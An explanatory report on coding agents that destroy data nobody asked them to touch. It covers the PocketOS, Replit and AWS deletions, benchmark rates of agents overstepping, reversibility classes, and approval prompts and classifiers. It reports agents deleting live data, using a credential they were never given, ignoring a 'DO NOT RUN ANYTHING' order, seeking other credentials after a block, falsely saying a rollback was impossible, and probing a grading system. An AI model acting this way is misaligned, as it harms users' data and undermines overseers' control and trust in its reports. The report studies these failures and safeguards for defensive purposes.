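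An agent's description of a system's state is more useful than its explanation of why it acted, because someone can verify the description. The developers in the two Reddit cases could count the missing tables and files, and by their accounts the agents had described the damage correctly. A company should want agents that report damage at once, but it should not treat their explanations as the findings of an investigation.

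### Who was to blame

Crane blames Cursor, Railway and the way Railway stored backups, and leaves discussion of the model for a later article. He argues that PocketOS followed vendors' advice by paying for the best model on the market and writing explicit safety rules. Cursor says in its documentation that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop commands from destroying production systems. Crane does not explain why they failed. The agent used a general-purpose program for sending web requests, so a guardrail would have had to detect the word "volumeDelete" in the text of a request.

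He also cites an earlier failure of Cursor's Plan Mode, a setting that is supposed to limit the agent to reading until the user approves its plan. A user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", but the agent ran more commands. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a "critical bug" in Plan Mode. A vendor that advertises a restriction is more responsible when that restriction fails than when a model ignores an instruction in a prompt.

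Crane's case against Railway is stronger. The day before the deletion, Railway had promoted a new connection for AI agents, which Crane says used the same permission system. Abdelwahab answers that the new connection uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools, and that PocketOS's agent bypassed such protections by calling an older part of the API. The agent did call the older part, but Railway ran that too and had left it without the delay that protected dashboard users. Tom's Hardware reads Abdelwahab's statement as an admission of some culpability.

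Abdelwahab partly blames how agents behave. He argues that a person who makes a mistake stops and asks for help, while an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse. Grigorev's agent did keep going, moving to a broader command when the narrower ones failed, but the agents in the two Reddit cases both stopped and told the developer.

Other commentators blame the customers. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, the failure began when PocketOS allowed the agent to operate with production-level access. If Crane's account is correct, PocketOS did not know that the token the agent found gave it such access. Even so, the company had left the token where the agent could read it. It also had no recent backup outside the volume, although Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups. In his post, Crane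 does not count either as his company's mistake.

Grigorev wrote that the deletion "was my fault", and Tom's Hardware also attributed it to improper supervision. Reddit users also criticised Craig, who admitted that he had not properly used GitHub to keep copies of his work elsewhere. The Stack was sceptical of Lemkin for accepting the agent's claim about the rollback. Lemkin asked how anyone could use a tool in production if it ignored all orders and deleted the database.

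Blame depends partly on who could have set up a safeguard that worked even when everyone else made a mistake. At PocketOS that was Railway, because every deletion had to pass through its systems and it had already built the delay. Railway therefore bears the largest share of the blame for the deletion, while PocketOS is mainly responsible for having no recent copy of its own. AWS offered Grigorev deletion protection, but he had not switched it on, so he bears most of the responsibility in that case, as he accepts. Craig had no hosting company between the agent and his files, so only his own settings and Anthropic's defaults for Claude Code could have limited what the agent deleted.

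The model's developer also bears some responsibility, most clearly in the PocketOS case. The agent's mistake about the volume could have been an honest one, but its use of the token was a separate fault. PocketOS had created that token for web addresses, and nobody had given it to the agent for this task. Using it to delete a volume would have been wrong even if the volume had held only test data.

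## How often coding agents take destructive actions nobody requested

The deletions at PocketOS and Replit show that coding agents can destroy live data, but not how often they do. News reports cover only publicised failures, and nobody publishes the number of sessions in which an agent deleted nothing. If agents completed a billion tasks and five serious deletions became public, the reported rate would be one in 200 million. If only one deletion in a thousand became public, the true rate would be one in 200,000. Both totals are invented, and no published figures can replace them.

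Researchers can count safe runs as well as failures by giving agents tasks in a test environment. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests what agents do with vague requests for routine operations work, such as deleting old files and restarting servers. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents harmless tasks and records anything they do beyond what the user asked. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has agents repair broken servers and databases in a more realistic setting, then searches the logs for dangerous commands. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) looks for damage left behind by agents that completed their task.

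| Study | Tasks | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 69 operations tasks, each worded in 32 ways | 2,208 prompts, five combinations of agent and model | Agents overstepped in 27.0–46.3% of runs |
| Qu and colleagues | 500 harmless tasks that offer a chance to do too much | About 7,500 runs, 15 combinations | Agents overstepped in 0.2–27.7% of runs |
| Gao and colleagues | 12 infrastructure repairs | Logs from 515 attempts, 18 combinations | 3 destructive commands among 16,511 |
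| Chen and colleagues | 150 tasks that had already led an agent to cause harm | One attempt per task by each of four models | Agents completed the task but caused harm in 58.2% of runs |

The rates differ so widely mainly because the studies chose different kinds of task and counted different things.

### What agents do with a vague instruction

Ji and colleagues based their tasks on documented accidents, security flaws and the known behaviour of tools. Each task has 32 versions, which share the same test environment and correct action but differ in how clearly the instruction states the action, how precisely it identifies the target, and how much damage a mistake could do.

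One task is to delete stale branches, which are lines of development in a code repository that nobody uses any more. The clearest instruction names the branch, while a vague one uses a phrase such as "the old one", which fits several. The agent can list the candidates, so it could ask which one the user means. But in the logs, agents given a vague target tended to pick a plausible object from what they found nearby and act on it. Here, that means deleting a branch that somebody may still need. A program compares the environment before and after the run. Deleting the wrong branch counts as overstepping, and so does using a more destructive command than necessary on the right one.

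Among the runs in which the agent acted, 67.9 percent were fully correct when the instruction named a unique target. With the vaguest targets, 8.6 percent were fully correct, and the agent acted on a wrong object in 75.1 percent.

The severity of the possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the instruction described a contained system, and in 64.0 percent when it described a shared or live one where nobody could undo a mistake. A careful engineer would hesitate more in the second case. Only the wording of the instruction differed, though, so a stronger signal in the environment might have had more effect.

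Most of the prompts were deliberately vague, so these rates don't represent everyday work. The paper's summary also gives a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8 percent, which excludes runs in which the agent took no action.

### Why the prompt cannot simply state what is allowed

Researchers must define what an agent was allowed to do before they can say it overstepped. Qu and colleagues point out that writing the limits into the prompt, the obvious method, changes the test. The agent then only has to follow a list, whereas users usually leave it to work out the limits itself.

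In one scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth, ".env.old", holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents shown deleted that file. The prompt did not list the two files to delete, because that would have given away the answer.

The researchers tested 76 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one prompt in each pair included text stating the permitted scope. Removing this text raised the share of runs in which Claude Code overstepped from 0 to 17.1 percent with the model GLM-4.6, and from 3.9 to 15.8 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. An agent that oversteps in about one in six tasks when the scope is not stated could therefore get a perfect score on a test that always states it.

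It is uncertain how much stating the limits reduces destructive actions. Across all 500 tasks, which also varied in other ways, the rate was only about three percentage points lower when the limits were stated, and that difference could be chance. Stating them still takes users little effort, but it is not a reliable safeguard. In one run, an agent deleted a file marked "do not delete".

The headline rates also need some correction before they can be used to estimate how often agents destroy things. Human reviewers checked 50 runs and agreed with only 19 of the 25 that the automatic test had flagged. All six false alarms came from one type of scenario with a faulty check. Overstepping also includes actions that destroy nothing, such as reading private files and weakening login checks.

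Cleanup tasks are closer to the accidents described earlier. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Code overstepped in 8 percent of cleanup tasks and Google's Gemini CLI in 36 percent. The open-source agent OpenHands overstepped in 20 percent of them, although it had the lowest rate across all tasks, 2.3 percent.

### Damage behind a completed task

Chen and colleagues give an example in which the user would have little reason to suspect a problem. The original task was to append a second file to the first and renumber the lines, using a script that could run more than once. The researchers added a requirement that the script not append content it had already merged. The agent met this requirement by emptying the second file after copying it. The merged file was correct, but the user had not asked for the second file to be changed.

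The four models completed 95.1 percent of these tasks, but only 37.0 percent without causing the harm the researchers were looking for. The high failure rate is largely a result of how the researchers built the test. In each search, they reworded an ordinary task up to five times until an agent caused harm, and they kept only the tasks that led to harm. The first rewording led to harm in 16 to 21 percent of searches, depending on which model wrote it. Even that rate is higher than normal, because the model was trying to provoke a mistake. Human reviewers also rejected 4 of the 25 final tasks they checked, for instance because the supposed harm was not clearly outside the request.

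Gao and colleagues did not reword tasks to provoke harm, and they found far less harm. Of the 27 commands their search flagged, 22 were attempts to inspect or use the grading system, two switched off a security program, and three destroyed data. In one type of case, an agent wiped a database server to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. Three destructive commands in 515 attempts would mean that at most 0.6 percent of attempts included one.

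This figure is probably too low. A language model searched the logs and could have missed commands, and some combinations of agent and model had logs for only one or three of their 36 attempts. Some damage also comes from commands that look harmless. One task was to recover a database using a file of recent changes. Opening the database could erase that file's contents, and 13 of the 18 combinations made this mistake at least once. A search for dangerous-looking commands could easily miss this mistake or the "prisma migrate diff" command described earlier.

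### Whether newer models do better

Newer models from the same company seem somewhat safer. In the unusually difficult tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 completed the task but caused harm in 72.0 percent of runs, compared with 56.2 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Pro and GPT-5.6-Sol were 53.7 and 50.7 percent, a difference small enough to be chance.

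A model that completes more tasks can also do more damage. In the study by Ji and colleagues, DeepSeek-v4 had the highest share of fully correct runs, at 36.8 percent, but it also overstepped most often, in 46.3 percent of runs. It acted in 83 percent of runs, compared with about 48 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The software around the model may matter more than the model itself. Qu and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in several agents and found that it overstepped in 27.7 percent of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1 percent in OpenHands. Across three models, OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks than Claude Code, so its lower rate did not come from doing less work.

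### Whether asking first reduces harm

Qu and colleagues describe OpenHands as an agent that asks before continuing, and they credit this for its low rate. Their experiment does not prove that asking is the cause, because the agents differ in many other ways and they had switched off OpenHands' confirmation setting.

The results from Ji and colleagues are mixed. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked a question in about 40 percent of runs and overstepped in 27 to 28 percent, while DeepSeek-v4 almost never asked and overstepped far more often. But these are different models. A fairer comparison is Codex-5.1-mini, an OpenAI model that they ran in two agents:

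| Agent running Codex-5.1-mini | Asked a question | Overstepped | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 10.5% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Codex | 31.8% | 32.6% | 15.5% |

The model asked questions three times as often in Codex but overstepped just as much. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and silent stops, not mistakes. Agents also asked more often when the target was vague, but hardly more often when a mistake could do more damage.

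Nobody answered the agents' questions in these tests, so the figures understate what asking could achieve. If the user replied with the exact name, the agent would be in much the same position as if it had received a clear instruction. With a clear instruction, it chose a wrong object in 9.6 percent of the runs in which it acted, compared with 75.1 percent without one. *Ask or Assume?* (2026) supports this with its finding that coding agents that asked for missing information performed about as well as agents with full instructions, though the study measured completed tasks and not harm. Asking probably reduces harm when the agent recognises that it is missing something and the user knows the answer.

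### Attempts, damage and permanent loss

An agent can attempt a destructive action without succeeding, because a gate may stop it. If it succeeds, someone may still be able to restore what it destroyed. The chance of an irreversible loss on one task is therefore a product:

p(loss) = p(attempt) × p(success, given an attempt) × p(no recovery, given success)

The studies mostly measure the first two steps. Gao and colleagues looked for attempts by searching for commands, while Chen and colleagues looked for damage by checking the files and settings at the end of each run. The agents tested by Ji and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues worked without approval prompts, so an attempt was more likely to succeed than it would be at a company that uses such prompts.

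None of the four studies measured how often a loss would have been permanent. The test environments were disposable, so the researchers had no reason to try to recover their contents. Some of the damage would have been easy to repair. The lines from the emptied file, for example, were still in the merged one, but the deleted passwords had no other copy in the test. Replit and PocketOS both got their data back, so counting every successful deletion as irreversible would exaggerate the danger.

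### From a small rate to a likely event

Qu and colleagues found the lowest rate in OpenHands with the model MiniMax-M2.7, which overstepped once in 485 completed runs. If a company gave this agent 100 tasks a day, and one in ten offered the same kind of opportunity to overstep, the agent would face 2,500 such tasks in a year of 250 working days. The earlier formula for broken instructions, P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, also gives the chance of at least one overstep in n of these tasks.

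At a rate of 1 in 485, the probability of at least one unrequested destructive action passes 50 percent after 336 of these tasks, or about seven weeks, and exceeds 99 percent within the year. The estimate is weak because it rests on a single event in 485 runs, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 0.04 percent. Even then, the probability for the year would be about 63 percent.

Most of these oversteps would not be disasters. Suppose that one in ten destroys something important, and that nobody can restore it in one of every five such cases. The chance of a permanent loss on each of the 2,500 tasks is then

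1/485 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/24,250

and the chance of at least one in the year is about 10 percent. Most companies would see no such loss and might conclude that their agent was safe. But among 100 companies like this one, about ten would suffer one every year.

The formula assumes that the tasks are independent, meaning that an overstep on one doesn't change the chance of an overstep on the next. Real tasks often share a cause of failure, such as a developer who habitually writes vague instructions or a token that gives access to too much. For the same average rate, shared causes make a company more likely to get through the year without any loss. They also make a second loss more likely after the first, unless the company removes the shared cause.

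## What can be restored afterwards, and by whom

Whether a loss is permanent often depends on other people. Recovering deleted data depends on who kept a copy and who is allowed to use it, and reversing a mistaken trade depends on whether the exchange agrees to cancel it.

### Trades cancelled after the 2010 flash crash

Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly wrong prices, even though trades normally bind both sides. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, Schapiro (2010), then chairman of the SEC, told the US Senate how they did so after the flash crash. As the markets closed on 6 May, officials from the exchanges agreed on a common standard, under which they would cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices 60 percent or more away from the last price at or before 2:40.

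The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) reports 20,761 cancelled trades in 326 of the 7,878 securities traded in that period. Exchange-traded funds made up 227 of the 326. Nasdaq cancelled 12,306 trades and the New York Stock Exchange cancelled none, probably because it had slowed trading in the fastest-moving shares. The shares in the cancelled trades were worth $212.4 million at their 2:40 p.m. prices.

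The cut-off produced very different results for similar sales. If a share was trading at $40 at 2:40, an investor who sold it for $15.90 got the share back, while one who sold it for $16.10 lost $23.90. In exchange-traded funds alone, the exchanges let stand about 21,700 trades priced between 10 and 60 percent below the 2:40 level, more than they cancelled in all securities.

Traders could not have known the cut-off while trading, because the rules set only minimum thresholds and let the exchanges choose higher ones. For isolated errors, the exchanges typically chose 10 to 20 percent.

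Cancelling more trades would have harmed people on the other side. Suppose a trader bought 1,000 of the $40 shares at $15 and sold them a few minutes later at $30, for a profit of $15,000. The exchange cancels the purchase, but the sale stands because $30 is only 25 percent below $40. The trader now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at about $40, so the profit becomes a loss of about $10,000. FOW reports that firms considered the risk of cancelled trades when deciding whether to resume trading that afternoon. That risk may have kept away some of the buyers the market needed.

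### Why most of Knight's trades stood

In September 2010 the SEC approved rules that fixed the thresholds in advance. They appear in the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc.; Chicago Board Options* (2010):

| Securities affected within five minutes | Distance from the reference price |
|---|---|
| 20 or more | 30 percent |
| 5 to 19 | 10 percent |
| Fewer than 5 | 10 percent for shares up to $25, 5 percent up to $50, 3 percent above $50 |

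The reference price is usually the last price before the suspect trade, though in larger events the exchanges may choose an earlier one. Exchanges can no longer raise the threshold when five or more securities are involved. A separate provision for malfunctions covers only an exchange's own systems, so a broker cannot use it when its own software fails.

Knight was such a broker. It wanted to cancel many of its trades, but the SEC held to the new rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Please Tell the Regulators That There Was A Wall St Created Financial* (2012), a post by the advocacy group Better Markets. The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, whose shares had risen from $3.50 to $14.76. Daily Maverick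 also lists China Cord Blood and E-House.

With 140 stocks affected, the 30 percent threshold would have applied. If Knight's router had disrupted only 19 stocks, the threshold would have been 10 percent, so the size of the accident made it harder to undo. The threshold is higher for larger events because a price move across many stocks is more likely to reflect real news, and cancelling the trades would affect more people. But the 20-stock cutoff is arbitrary, and one commenter warned the SEC in 2010 that a trader might deliberately push an event across it.

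Even with a 10 percent threshold, Knight would have suffered much of its loss. The firm lost about 7 cents on each dollar of its unwanted positions, which suggests that most of the trades were at prices only moderately out of line. The damage came from the number of trades, but price was the only criterion in the rules.

Schapiro defended the result in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012), a law firm's note, saying that clearly defined rules had given the market certainty about which trades the exchanges could cancel. The refusal nearly destroyed Knight, but it seems right. The people who traded with Knight had done nothing wrong, and many had probably already relied on the trades. A broker that could cancel its mistaken trades would also have less reason to build the capital limit that Knight lacked.

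### Who recovered the deleted data

Restoring deleted data is usually easier than reversing a transaction, because no other party has grounds to object. In the three best-known cases involving AI agents, most or all of the data was recovered, but in only one could the customer recover it without outside help.

Railway needed more than 30 hours to restore PocketOS's database from its off-site disaster backups after a nine-second deletion. The restored database would not have contained the bookings that Crane's customers had taken in the meantime, so someone still had to combine the two sets of records.

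Lemkin could use Replit's rollback himself, without help from the company's staff. The obstacle was the agent's false statement that a rollback was impossible. He tried it anyway, and it worked. A user who rolls back can still lose any work done after the saved state.

The deletion of Grigorev's course platform also removed the automatic snapshots in his AWS account. He contacted Amazon, whose support staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his own account. The database, including the students' work, was back about 24 hours after the deletion. The support plan he bought to get faster help added about 10 percent to his AWS bill.

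Neither Crane nor Grigorev could have planned on these recoveries, because a different host might have kept no hidden copy. A customer deciding what an agent may do can safely count only on copies they know about and have tried to restore.

### Backups that one command can delete

A backup protects data only against events that leave the backup intact. PocketOS kept its ordinary backups on the same volume as its database. If the agent had changed some records by mistake, Crane could have restored an earlier version, but the agent deleted the whole volume, including the backups.

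A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each year that someone deletes the volume, and a 1 percent chance that a backup at another site is unusable when needed. If the two events are independent, the chance of losing both copies is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the backup is on the same volume as the original, deleting the volume removes both copies, so the chance of losing the data stays at 1 in 100. Adding five more backups to that volume would not change it.

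A backup in another building is still at risk if the credential that can delete the original can also delete the backup. An agent with that credential can mistakenly destroy both copies while freeing up space or removing an apparent duplicate, because deleting the second takes only one more request. To make the copies independent, a company has to keep the permission to delete backups away from any account the agent can use.

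PocketOS's token could not delete Railway's disaster backups, but PocketOS could not restore them either, so Crane had to wait for Railway. A company can avoid that wait by keeping its own backup with a second provider, under a credential that the production system never uses. With a nightly backup of this kind, PocketOS would have risked losing only a day's bookings.

### Five classes of reversibility

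If recovery depends on copies and permissions, a company could record both before it lets an agent act. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose a standard way of doing so. Their scheme puts each action into one of five classes:

| Class | Name | What recovery requires |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent |
| R1 | Restorable | A recorded earlier state that the person or agent can write back |
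| R2 | Compensable | A further action that reaches an acceptable result at a known, limited cost |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort |
| R4 | Irreversible | No recovery is possible |

An action belongs in R1 only if exact restoration is possible, which takes three conditions:

- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already write that state back without another person's help.
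- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

PocketOS and its host, Railway, differed on the second condition. Railway had recorded the earlier state, but Crane could not write it back, so the deletion was at best R3. It would have been R4 if Railway had kept no disaster backups. Knight's trades failed the third condition as soon as they went through, because each one had a counterparty.

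The scheme's rating also depends on how a tool is used, so a database tool might be R4 in general but R0 for a narrowly defined request that only reads. A program applies these rules in a fixed order and treats any action it does not recognise as R4.

### When a restored copy erases later work

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether common ways of undoing a change work. Their clearest experiment, which used files, shows how a successful restoration can destroy data.

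Suppose a company keeps its opening hours and prices in one file. At 9:00 the system saves a snapshot, and at 9:05 an agent changes the opening hours by mistake. At 9:30 an employee corrects a price. At 10:00 someone notices the wrong hours and restores the 9:00 snapshot. This fixes the hours but also undoes the price correction, and the employee may not find out until a customer complains.

By the usual test, the restoration succeeded, since the file matches the snapshot exactly. The researchers therefore checked separately whether later work had survived. They compared three methods on four versions of a small text file:

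| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole snapshot | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Leaves the file alone | Leaves the file alone |

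A three-way merge compares three versions of the file, from before the agent's edit, just after it, and now. In the example, the opening hours changed between the first two versions, so the merge reverses that change. The price changed only between the second and third, so the merge keeps the new price. If both edits are on the same line, the program cannot determine which words to keep, and a person has to decide.

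A similar problem occurred in the Git experiments. Git records work as a series of commits, and its "soft reset" can remove the most recent one from the branch. This correctly undid an agent's commit when no other commit had followed it. After a colleague had added another commit, the same command removed that one instead and left the agent's mistake in place. The colleague's file was still on disk, so the damage was repairable. Checking that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented the error.

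In another test, the agent made its commit in the middle of a merge, while Git was combining two lines of work. The reset restored the files but lost Git's record that a merge was under way.

SQLite, a small database program, behaved much like the files. An agent created a table, and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. In another test, the agent changed a value, and the change was already final when the tool returned, so the database's own rollback command could not undo it. Saving the old value beforehand allowed the program to restore it unless someone had changed the row since, in which case the program kept the newer value.

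These results also apply to PocketOS. If Railway had restored the database over one in which customers had already re-entered their bookings, it could have erased a day of their work. A slower recovery can destroy more of the work people have done since the loss.

### How far to trust the labels

The experiments are small and their outcomes are easy to check, but the researchers chose the cases deliberately and never tested two people writing at the same time. The experiments show that certain ways of undoing a change fail, but not how often this happens in practice.

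The labels are less certain. Waghmare and Sufi published a registry of 536 tools, of which 333 are labeled R0 and 115 are labeled R4. All the labels are drafts written with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. For 139 of these, he approved AI-proposed ratings in batches. He is a coauthor of the paper, so the review was not independent.

His ratings matched the registry for 75 of the 148 tools, or 50.7 percent. He classed 67 tools as harder to undo than the registry had, and 6 as easier. The paper attributes the differences partly to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might see the change. It does not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy, because some of the AI's proposals were also wrong.

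Sufi disagreed most with the registry's R1 labels, where a mistake would do the most harm because the scheme suggests that an agent may use R1 tools first and tell the user afterwards. Of the 31 tools the registry listed as R1, he kept only one there and rated the other 30 harder to undo. He agreed with 30 of the 34 R4 labels he checked. A company could reasonably use the registry's R4 labels as warnings, but it should test an R1 label on its own systems before relying on it.

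One test suggests that no label marking an agent's tool as reversible or irreversible can be right everywhere. The researchers typed text into a web form, closed the tab and reopened it. The unsaved text came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari.

### Compensating actions

When nobody can restore the earlier state, a compensating action may still help, like the cancellations made by Gray's travel agent. In 1987 Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem turned this idea into a general method for long database jobs, which they called a saga. The designer splits the job into steps T₁, T₂ and so on, and writes a compensating action for each, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating actions in reverse order:

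T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

If an agent has booked a flight and a hotel but can't find a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The customer may still have to pay cancellation fees. Zhai and colleagues make the same point about a mistaken email, which the recipient has still read even if a correction follows. They argue that neither better planning nor a better model can avoid such losses once the action has happened. This follows from their definitions, but in practice it means that a company can reduce the losses only by changing the tools, for example by adding a free cancellation period.

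An agent that can undo its work must also determine how much to undo. When a user changes an instruction halfway through a task, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new instruction and undoes the work from there. In tests with simulated tools, this gave results about as good as starting again, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

A saga begins to compensate only when something fails, so it does not react to a mistaken step that succeeds. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, look for the way back before the agent acts. A person first writes down, for each tool, which other tool reverses it or compensates for it. When the agent proposes an action, the program searches this list for a sequence of steps that would undo it, and gives each step a score:

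- An exact reversal scores w, the author's confidence in the entry, from just above 0 to 1.
- A compensation scores w × (1 − loss), where "loss" stands for costs such as a fee.
- A step with no way back scores 0.

A sequence gets the score of its weakest step, and the program blocks any sequence that scores below 0.80. If w is 0.95, a cancellation with a loss of 0.1 scores 0.855 and passes, while one with a loss of 0.25 scores about 0.71 and is blocked. The program blocks any sequence that includes a step nobody can undo, however good the other steps are.

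The researchers tried this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the smaller models gained 0.11 to 0.18 points, on a scale from 0 to 1, on the airline tasks. But one larger model, gpt-oss-120B, fell from 0.455 to 0.213 on the shop tasks. Some customers ask for actions that are hard to reverse, and an agent that refuses to take those actions fails the task.

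These scores measure completed tasks, so they do not show how much harm the program prevented. Part of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions by weak models. The program also approves actions without first testing the undo sequence. Like an R1 label, the sequence is a prediction that recovery will work, and it depends on someone having described the tools correctly.

### Disclosure, which no backup undoes

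Backups and compensating actions work on stored data, so they cannot make a person or company forget information. Waghmare and Sufi therefore put sending content to outsiders in R4 even when the sender can delete the message afterwards, and their rules do not let a company use a backup as a reason to lower that class.

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent opened the files.

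Reading a file does not damage it, so Medicare had nothing to restore. A gate that considered only what an action changes might have classed the agent's request as R0 because it was a read. The harm came from who had gained access, and it became irreversible when the files were opened. OpenAI could delete any copies it held and prevent further access, but it could not undo the access that had already occurred.

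A quicker report could still have limited the consequences. Someone whose personal details have leaked can watch for fraud, and an agency can change a password or withdraw a document that is no longer secret. Until 10 September, the government could not use what OpenAI knew to decide whether any of these steps were needed. By then, OpenAI had known what its agent had done for at least ten days, and possibly for more than a month.

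## Asking a person or a second model to approve each action

A harmful action that can't be undone has to be stopped before it happens. To do this, coding agents commonly use an approval prompt, which shows the user a proposed command and waits for them to allow or refuse it.

Requiring approval for each action seems to solve the timing problem. A deletion can finish in seconds, as at PocketOS, but a request awaiting approval can wait an hour without causing damage. The user no longer has to be fast, but now has to predict the result instead of seeing it. A line of code that would empty a database may look routine, even though the empty database would be an obvious problem.

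### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had put the figure at 93 percent in March.

Most prompts are for harmless commands, so even a careful person might approve 97 percent of them. But the way people configure the tool suggests that many have stopped checking commands before they run. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off.

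People who are asked to approve too many actions develop approval fatigue. They approve prompts without reading them or find a way to stop them appearing, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed a window of 711 messages.

Researchers outside Anthropic have found the same pattern. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skimmed, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". People tend to overstate their diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably lower than reported.

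*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without approval prompts, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few involved both.

### People and a classifier given the same dangerous commands

Anthropic's strongest evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

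Anthropic compared their answers with those of auto mode, a setting in which a second model approves or blocks commands in place of the user. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked only by auto mode and 6 only by people. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
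|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode alone missed 116 dangerous commands. If a person could also have blocked commands, 110 would still have passed.

That is less than one would expect if the testers and auto mode made mistakes independently. The testers would then have caught 13.6 percent of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 16, but they caught only 6. A second reviewer helps most when it fails for different reasons than the first, and the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been harder for people to recognise too.

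People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who approved quickly from the start.

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published these results to justify making auto mode the default for individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose. An engineer might read a command more carefully if it would run on the company's live database. The test with planted commands also doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless ones, so a program that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent.

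Even so, auto mode blocked more than six times as many commands as the testers did. To close that gap, people would have to be far more careful on their own systems than the testers were. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that auto mode would still have let 11 percent of the dangerous commands through.

### What the classifier judges

The second model in auto mode is a classifier that allows or blocks proposed actions. Its decisions depend on what an action would do, regardless of how the command looks, and on whether the user authorised it. Reading files needs no approval, and neither does editing files in the project folder, because those edits are usually easy to review and reverse.

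If a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" and it starts deleting branches from the shared server, the classifier should block it because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier should also block an agent that runs into a login error and starts searching for other credentials, as the agent at PocketOS did.

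After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions. It missed 17 percent, or about nine, of 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent. The sample of overeager actions includes only those that an employee refused or someone later flagged, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

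Anthropic could have caught more of these actions by accepting more false alarms. The classifier runs a quick first check, then runs a second check on whatever the first one flags. The first check alone missed only 6.6 percent of the overeager actions but wrongly blocked 8.5 percent of the ordinary ones. At that rate, an agent that takes 500 ordinary actions a day would be wrongly blocked more than 40 times, compared with twice under the full process. Users interrupted 40 times a day might well switch auto mode off.

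### Mistaking related consent for permission

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history in the shared repository. The user asked for work on that code but never mentioned overwriting anything. The classifier can make the same mistake when the user approved a similar action earlier in the session.

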